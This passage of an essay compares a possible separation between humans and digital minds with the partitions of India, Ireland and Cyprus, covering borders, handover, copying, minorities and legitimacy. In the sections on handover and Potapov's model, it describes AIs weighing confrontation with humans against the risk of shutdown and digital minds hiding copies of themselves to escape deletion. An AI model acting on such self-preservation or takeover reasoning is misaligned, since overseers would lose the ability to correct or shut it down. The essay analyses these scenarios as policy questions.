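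Yudkowsky also rejects the argument from comparative advantage. Trade can benefit both sides and still leave the weaker side without enough to live on, as happened to horses when cars replaced them. And even if humans could sell something to the AI, the AI might value their land and sunlight more than what they sell.

One reply is that Arnault does not rob people of $77 either, and that humans would be asking to keep something they already have. But Arnault lives under laws that he cannot easily break, and a superintelligence might not be constrained in this way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that AIs might care at least slightly about the people who already exist, which could be enough because sparing them would take so few resources. Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would develop such concern by default. No superintelligence exists to test either view, and experience with present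 AI systems may be a poor guide to one that no longer needs human approval.

Yudkowsky's example also shows a weakness in Caviola's proposed division of territory. If digital minds governed everything beyond Earth, they could block Earth's sunlight without crossing its border. A treaty would have to guarantee sunlight, as Singapore's separation agreement guaranteed its water supply.

### One law or two

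The economist Robin Hanson thinks humans should worry less about whether AIs share their values and more about whether humans and AIs obey the same law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living among far more capable AIs with retiring to a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson argues that humans could live comfortably on their savings if the AIs used the same law with humans as among themselves.

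Hanson opposes segregation in *Seek Peace, Not Values*. He wants humans and AIs to live among each other, so that many alliances include members of both groups. He also wants the same institutions to settle disputes within and between the groups, with as few formal differences in treatment as possible. Kaufmann would see living intermingled as dangerous after a war, but Hanson is describing groups that have not fought one.

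*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, by a sceptic whom Hanson partly persuaded, raises the obvious objection. Powerful AIs would seem to gain by stealing humans' property whenever it was worth more to them than anything the humans would produce with it, even after subtracting what the AIs would lose by stealing it. Hanson's approach suggests that they could lose a lot. If the strongest AIs could rob humans for being weak, weaker AIs would have reason to fear being next, and might defend humans to protect themselves.

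That protection fails if everyone can see that only one group will be robbed. Salib and Goldstein cite Edward I, who expelled England's Jews when his debts to them came due. Christian property owners did not have to conclude that they would be next. AIs might be equally confident that a rule against humans would never apply to them.

Separate jurisdictions would make it easier for digital minds to write a rule allowing them to seize Earth, since they could do so without changing any law they used among themselves. Under a shared legal system they would have to change the law, but if they could vote, they might soon have the majority to do it.

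## What carries over from partition to a human–digital separation

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI would be a person, conscious or not, if it had a sense of justice and could form and revise its own idea of a good life. They ask, but don't answer, whether humans and such AIs would share a legal order or deal with each other as separate peoples, and whether an individual could opt into the other group's constitution. No author seems to have compared a human–digital separation in any detail with the partitions of Ireland, India, Palestine and Cyprus, so the comparison below is an inference from that history.

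### Would it be a partition?

Under O'Leary's definition, a partition's border must cut through a homeland. Caviola's border between Earth and the rest of the universe would leave the human homeland whole, but it could cut digital minds off from theirs, depending on where they had lived. The first digital minds would almost certainly run in data centres on Earth, and some would remember a human life there. An emulation of a woman from Cork would know the city's streets as well as she did. If it chose to leave for Mars, it would be emigrating, but if a government sent it there because it ran on chips, the move would be closer to the population exchange of 1923, when Greek-speaking Muslims from Crete had to move to Turkey.

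Digital minds also could not leave on the day of separation. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, imagines machines building an industrial base on Mars, which has carbon, water ice and many useful metals. Potapov expects this to take decades or perhaps a century, even with much better robots. For most of that time the base would need precision parts and specialised tools from Earth.

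Until then, digital minds that wanted to govern themselves would need land, power stations, data centres and cables on Earth. All of these lie in some human community's homeland, so dividing them would be a partition in O'Leary's sense. A plan that would eventually look like emigration would therefore probably begin as a partition, and the history of partitions is most relevant to those early decades.

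The law is not ready for the later stage either. Countries may not claim territory in space, and a court on Earth cannot seize a server in orbit (JURIST, *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance*, 2026). Like Northern Cyprus, a digital government could control territory in practice while almost no country recognised its claim.

### Drawing the line

The rushed and secret border of 1947 did harm partly because officials did not know which government they would serve and people could not prepare. Planners dividing computers would have more time if they began early, but they would find it harder than Radcliffe did to choose a unit of division. He had to decide whether to count people by district or by tehsil, while they would have to decide whether to divide computers by power grid, building or rack. Their choice would be harder because the same chips might run self-determining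 minds, contented servants and software that nobody thinks is conscious.

People planning a human–digital separation could not rely on a census. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can copy itself and merge the copies.

The two sides might also experience the same deadline differently. To a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human, Radcliffe's five weeks would feel like 96 years. It could study every clause while human officials were still reading the first draft. The two days between independence and the announcement of the border would feel like five and a half years. Negotiators could agree to slow the digital minds down during the talks, but those minds might see that as an attempt to make them less capable.

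O'Leary discusses the political scientist Arend Lijphart's tests for a fair partition. All the affected groups should negotiate it, it should divide land and resources fairly, and the new states should be much less mixed than the old one. O'Leary thinks genuine agreement among everyone affected is very unlikely. A border between Earth and space could eventually do well on the last test, but it is hard to define a fair share of resources for a population whose size depends on how many resources it gets.

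Another proposal, by Jan and Birgitta Tullberg, would leave equal numbers of each group on the other's side of the border. O'Leary objects that equal proportions would be fairer. Among humans, either rule could guide a boundary commission, but copying digital minds could upset either balance within weeks. The Tullbergs would also let each state evict members of the other group, which O'Leary calls appalling and contrary to international law.

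### When control changes hands

In Punjab, the old authorities were losing control before the new ones could protect people. In a human–digital separation, the most important handover would be control of passwords, electricity and off switches. Until the handover, an owner could legally delete, retrain or copy a digital mind, but doing so afterwards would be an attack on a foreign citizen.

Both sides would therefore have reasons to act before the deadline. A company could secretly keep a copy of its best digital engineer and hand over the original. Digital minds that feared deletion could hide copies of themselves on other people's computers. Bostrom and Shulman point out that pirating software could amount to kidnapping if the software is a mind, and that a single theft could take much of a digital state's wealth. Each government might accuse the other of holding its citizens, and neither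 could easily prove that it had no copies.

However, a human–digital separation could happen in stages, whereas Britain handed over everything at once. Data centres could change hands one at a time, with inspectors from both sides, and later transfers could depend on how the earlier ones had gone. This would avoid a sudden collapse of authority, though it would give whichever side was losing power more time to consider an attack.

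Potapov thinks the prospect of leaving could make AIs more patient. The argument builds on a model in which an AI under human control always runs some risk of being shut down and can end that risk only by confronting humans. Potapov adds another option, in which the AI cooperates with humans while gradually becoming independent of Earth.

In an invented example, an AI has a 40% chance of surviving a confrontation and faces a 2% risk of shutdown each year under human control. Its chance of lasting a century that way is about 13%, so confrontation looks better. If it could become independent after 30 years, it would have a 55% chance of lasting until then, and waiting would be better. But if nervous humans raised the yearly risk to 4%, its chance of lasting 30 years would fall to 29%. Potapov accepts that humans may be unable to promise they will stay patient, and that an AI may be unable to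 prove it is peaceful.

Radha Kumar found that the prospect of partition tended to bring war closer, whereas Potapov expects the prospect of an exit to postpone it. Both could be right, because a militia in Bosnia or Punjab could strengthen its side's claim by driving people out of a village, but Mars has no inhabitants to drive out. A plan to divide land and power stations on Earth would bring back the incentive to seize them before the line was final.

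### Moving minds

Digital minds could travel as data, without convoys on foot or refugee trains that could be attacked. This would remove one of the main ways people died in 1947. Bostrom and Shulman think that a mind can survive a transfer from one computer to another, and that the transfer need not be wrong if the mind consents.

The same technology would make expulsion easier. Armies needed months to empty the towns and villages of Palestine, but whoever controlled a data centre could remove a million minds overnight, without seeing anyone leave.

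Moving a digital mind would usually mean copying it and deleting the original. Keeping the original would leave the mind on both sides of the border, but a mind that did not regard the copy as itself would see an order to delete the original as an execution. A treaty would have to settle what happens to originals before anyone moved, since digital minds might disagree as deeply as humans do about whether a copy is the same mind.

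Digital refugees would also need computers to run on. If there were too few computers, a government might keep refugees switched off in storage. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that switching off a digital system is only a longer version of the pauses it already makes between steps. If so, a short wait for new chips could be fairly harmless. But a population in storage can't organise, complain to journalists or try to go home, as people in a refugee camp can, so a government might postpone waking them indefinitely.

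Distance would still separate families. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a digital companion who moved there could exchange messages with a human partner on Earth but not talk in real time. Many companions would want to stay, or at least to leave a copy behind.

### Who would be on the wrong side?

Under Caviola's open border, many digital minds could stay on Earth, while a stricter plan might expel some of them. Either way, the two governments would be left with several groups whose position was unclear.

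| Group on the day of separation | Would they have to move? | Who might intervene for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital companions | Only if their right to stay did not cover living with a human | The digital government, and their human partners |
| Emulated relatives | Possibly, though many would remember being citizens | The digital government, and their human families |
| Digital workers | If they lost their permits or jobs | The digital government, in disputes over pay or safety |
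| Minds content to be owned | No, they would stay as property | The digital government, perhaps against their wishes |
| People with brain implants | Only if the law classed them as digital | Either government |
| Humans who live by digital firms | Only if they lived in digital territory and lost the right to stay | Human governments |

Emulated relatives would have an especially strong claim to remain. Suppose a man votes in an election, dies the next week and wakes up as an emulation. Caviola's plan would not let digital minds vote on Earth, so he would lose his vote in the country where he was born. His children would keep theirs and would probably support politicians who promised to restore his rights. Partition theorists mostly worry about minorities with allies across the border, but digital minorities would also have allies in the human majority's families.

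Marriages could cause similar disputes. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) predicts that some jurisdictions may let humans marry robots while others ban it. If the two governments disagreed, a couple's marriage could be valid on only one side of the border. The widow of a digital mind might then be unable to inherit its savings or visit its copies.

Officials would need a test to decide which people with implants counted as human. Officials in 1923 used religion, which was clear for most people. A device that restores hearing seems an easy case, but one that stores most of a person's memories is much harder. Any threshold would also give people a reason to avoid useful medical treatment, because they might lose their citizenship by accepting it.

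A partition on Earth could leave humans inside digital territory too, such as technicians and their families. Others would live elsewhere but depend on digital companies for their wages or pensions. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* holds that humans would keep their right to have their states protect them from AI harms, even if AIs also gained rights. A human government might conclude that it had a duty to act when a digital employer mistreated its citizens, and the digital government could claim the same duty towards digital minds in human territory. Both governments would then be kin states, each with a reason to intervene on behalf of a minority under the other's power.

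Digital minds that were content to be owned could cause the worst quarrel. Their owners would say they were happy, but the digital government might see them as slaves designed not to object. Bostrom and Shulman give the government's view some support by arguing that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it. Historical kin states usually claimed to speak for people who wanted at least some help, but here a government might invade to free minds that wanted to stay where they were.

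Caviola thinks that some of these servants could also come to want freedom over time, and one that did might send itself across the border within seconds. Its owner and the digital government would then disagree over whether this was theft or asylum. Before the American Civil War, many people escaped from slavery in the South to free states, and an 1850 law that made northern officials help return them led to one of the bitterest disputes between the two regions. Caviola's plan would leave large numbers of willing servants on Earth, so a similar dispute could begin soon after the separation.

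### How copying changes the minority problem

Partition theorists' view that a small minority is safe depends on the minority staying small. If the digital minds left on Earth started at 1% of the human population, or about 80 million, and doubled every month, they would outnumber humans after seven months, at more than 10 billion.

If *s* is their starting number as a share of the human population, the time they need to reach the same number as humans is

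months = log₂(1 ÷ *s*)

By this calculation, digital minds with a 1% share of the population would become a majority in 6.6 months. If a government first expelled 99 of every 100, the remaining 0.01% would take 13.3 months, so the expulsion would delay a digital majority by less than seven months. In Indian Punjab, by contrast, the near-complete removal of Muslims in 1947 has kept their share of the population very low for almost eighty years.

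A government could not be sure an expulsion was complete, because one copy hidden on a disk could restore the whole community. The government might keep searching homes and offices for years, and the searches could themselves become a grievance.

Denying the vote to digital residents would stop them winning elections, but it would raise a problem of legitimacy. The philosopher Bradford Saad argues in *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* that a government is illegitimate if it upholds the rights of only a small part of the population it rules. A state could quickly reach that point if it let a company mass-produce digital minds on its territory. Saad adds that minds with human values might well revolt against rule they saw as illegitimate, since humans often have. Caviola's plan avoids this only if the digital population on Earth stays small or consists mostly of visitors who have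 a vote elsewhere.

Since digital minds need computers to run, limiting the computing power available to them on Earth would work better than expelling them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest how a state could check private computers without spying on their owners. A digital inspector would look at everything, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the search. Everyone could examine its source code beforehand.

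Such a limit would have to cover both the number of minds and their speed, because the same chips could run more minds if each ran more slowly. Digital residents might also see a limit on copying as a limit on having children. But the limit would at least address what makes a digital minority different from a human one, whereas an expulsion would cause great suffering to gain a few months.

### A border without a settlement

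Cyprus has stayed mostly peaceful without a settlement partly because the balance of power there has changed little since 1974. A ceasefire between humans and digital minds might also begin without a settlement, but either side's strength could change greatly within a few years. Postponing the difficult questions would then be much riskier than it has been in Cyprus.

Property could become one of those questions. In *Demopoulos*, the European Court of Human Rights gave weight to the decades that other people had lived in Greek Cypriots' houses. If digital minds occupied a human company's data centre and ran 1,000 times faster than humans, they would live through 35 years there in about 13 days. A human court would presumably count calendar time, but a digital court might find that generations of minds had made the data centre their home before the owner could bring a claim.

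A settlement may also require people to stop thinking of the lost land as theirs. In the conclusion of *Homelands*, Shelef (2020) finds that partitions can resolve nationalist conflicts when beliefs about the extent of the homeland change. A new border is usually not enough to change these beliefs, and they are more likely to change where politicians in the society that lost the land have long competed with each other. The Republic of Ireland gave up its claim to the north in 1998, more than seventy years after partition.

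It is unclear whether digital minds would change their beliefs faster or slower than human communities do. They could have centuries of political debate in a single human year. But a digital refugee might live indefinitely with a perfect memory of the home it lost, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that such a mind could restore an earlier version of itself. A human community's grievances can fade as the people who suffered them die, although many grandchildren of Palestinian refugees still hold their families' grievances.

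### Why it might be easier than 1947

A good argument for separation is that humans and digital minds may need different things. Humans need air, water, farmland and mild temperatures. Potapov argues that machines could do without all of these, and that the best places for collecting energy or getting rid of heat may be unattractive to humans. If so, the two sides would have much less reason to fight than two villages that depend on the same canal.

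If digital minds lived mostly in space, there would be no mixed villages for militias to besiege. The two populations would also have no past massacres of each other to make them fear new ones, and no war would have hardened their identities.

People could also agree on the rules before the digital population existed. By the time Radcliffe arrived in India, thousands had already died and every district had an organised party to claim it. An early treaty could set the border, the rights of residents and the limits on copying while nobody yet knew who would gain from them. Developers could then try to create minds that would be happy with the arrangement. Bostrom and Shulman recommend creating minds whose preferences do not strongly conflict with those of existing people.

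This is the most important advantage, but it means the digital minds would have no part in negotiating the rules, so the arrangement would fail Lijphart's first test completely. Outsiders also wrote the Cypriot constitution of 1960, which broke down within about three years. Designing minds to accept the border might prevent a similar breakdown, but it would raise the same worry about engineered consent as designing contented servants. A fairer treaty would let digital minds renegotiate some terms later, which would give humans less certainty.

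*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that almost nobody has tried to think through what legal protections for digital people could look like. It says there is a case for giving them much the same economic rights as Salib and Goldstein propose, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving them more legitimate power.

The argument from different needs is also weaker in the early years. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that companies explicitly design AI systems to occupy the human niche by doing what humans have traditionally done. On Earth, digital minds would compete with humans for jobs, electricity and land to build on. Their needs might eventually differ from ours, but the border would have to survive until then.

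### Why it might be harder

Digital minds would depend on shared infrastructure even more than Punjab's farmers depended on their divided canals. *Against Coercion* (2026) lists energy, microchips and mechanical parts among the things they would need from humans. Farmers who lose their water may have weeks to find another supply, but a digital mind stops running as soon as its power goes off. The people of a digital district would call a deliberate power cut a massacre, even if the human government that ordered it called it a trade sanction. Humans might be just as vulnerable if they relied on digital workers to run their hospitals and banks.

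Mutual dependence could keep the peace for a while, because each side could badly hurt the other. But it may not stay mutual, since digital minds with their own factories and power stations would need human suppliers less each year. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to show that if an AI doesn't care about humans, they keep their pre-AI standard of living only while they have enough leverage over it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that large imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker group.

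This would be harder to fix because there would be no outside guarantor. Cyprus has UN peacekeepers, and even the 1923 exchange had some neutral supervisors. In a division between all humans and all digital minds, every army would belong to one side or the other. A jointly built treaty bot could serve as guarantor only if both sides trusted it and neither could overpower it.

Still, neither population would necessarily act as a bloc. Some digital minds might want to protect the humans they grew up with, and human countries would have their own rivalries. The mixed alliances Hanson hopes for could then form across the border. A strict separation would make them harder to form, which is a reason to prefer Caviola's open border to a closed one.

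Most of the advantages depend on an early agreement or on digital minds having already settled in space. The difficulties would be greatest in the decades between the two, when both populations still shared power grids and perhaps homes.

### Leaving some minds uncreated

Governments could also decide not to create self-determining digital minds. In *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, Saad distinguishes three aims. Prevention tries to stop anyone from creating digital minds. Protection allows them to exist but guards their basic interests, such as not suffering pointlessly. Integration gives them a place in society, for instance through contracts, property or votes. Saad notes that the list leaves out self-government by digital minds, which separate jurisdictions would provide.

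Prevention would avoid every dispute described above, but it could fail. Developers might move to a country with looser rules or hide the signs that a system was a digital mind. A separate digital jurisdiction would make prevention harder, because it could create any number of minds regardless of the law on Earth. A government that wanted to keep both options open would therefore have to try prevention first.

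Whether prevention is practical depends partly on how such minds would arise. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect AI persons to result from deliberate choices about design and training, which developers can refuse to make. Caviola thinks such minds could also arise by accident, which would make them much harder to prohibit. The American state laws that deny AI legal personhood would not prevent deliberate or accidental creation, because they govern how courts treat a system, not whether a company may build it.

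Protection on its own may be unstable. Saad argues that leading AI models already have abilities that would give them a wide range of interests if they mattered morally at all, so the first digital minds would probably deserve more than protection from harm. Protecting them would also reward AI systems for appearing to be digital minds, and digital minds could be copied so easily that a state couldn't look after them all. Integration has a similar problem in a democracy, where digital minds could multiply to gain votes.

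Saad suggests that early governance might do best to focus on preventing the creation of digital minds, because granting them full rights at humans' expense could cause a backlash. A country that waited could still create digital minds later, but once millions existed, it could not return to prevention without destroying them or forbidding them to reproduce.
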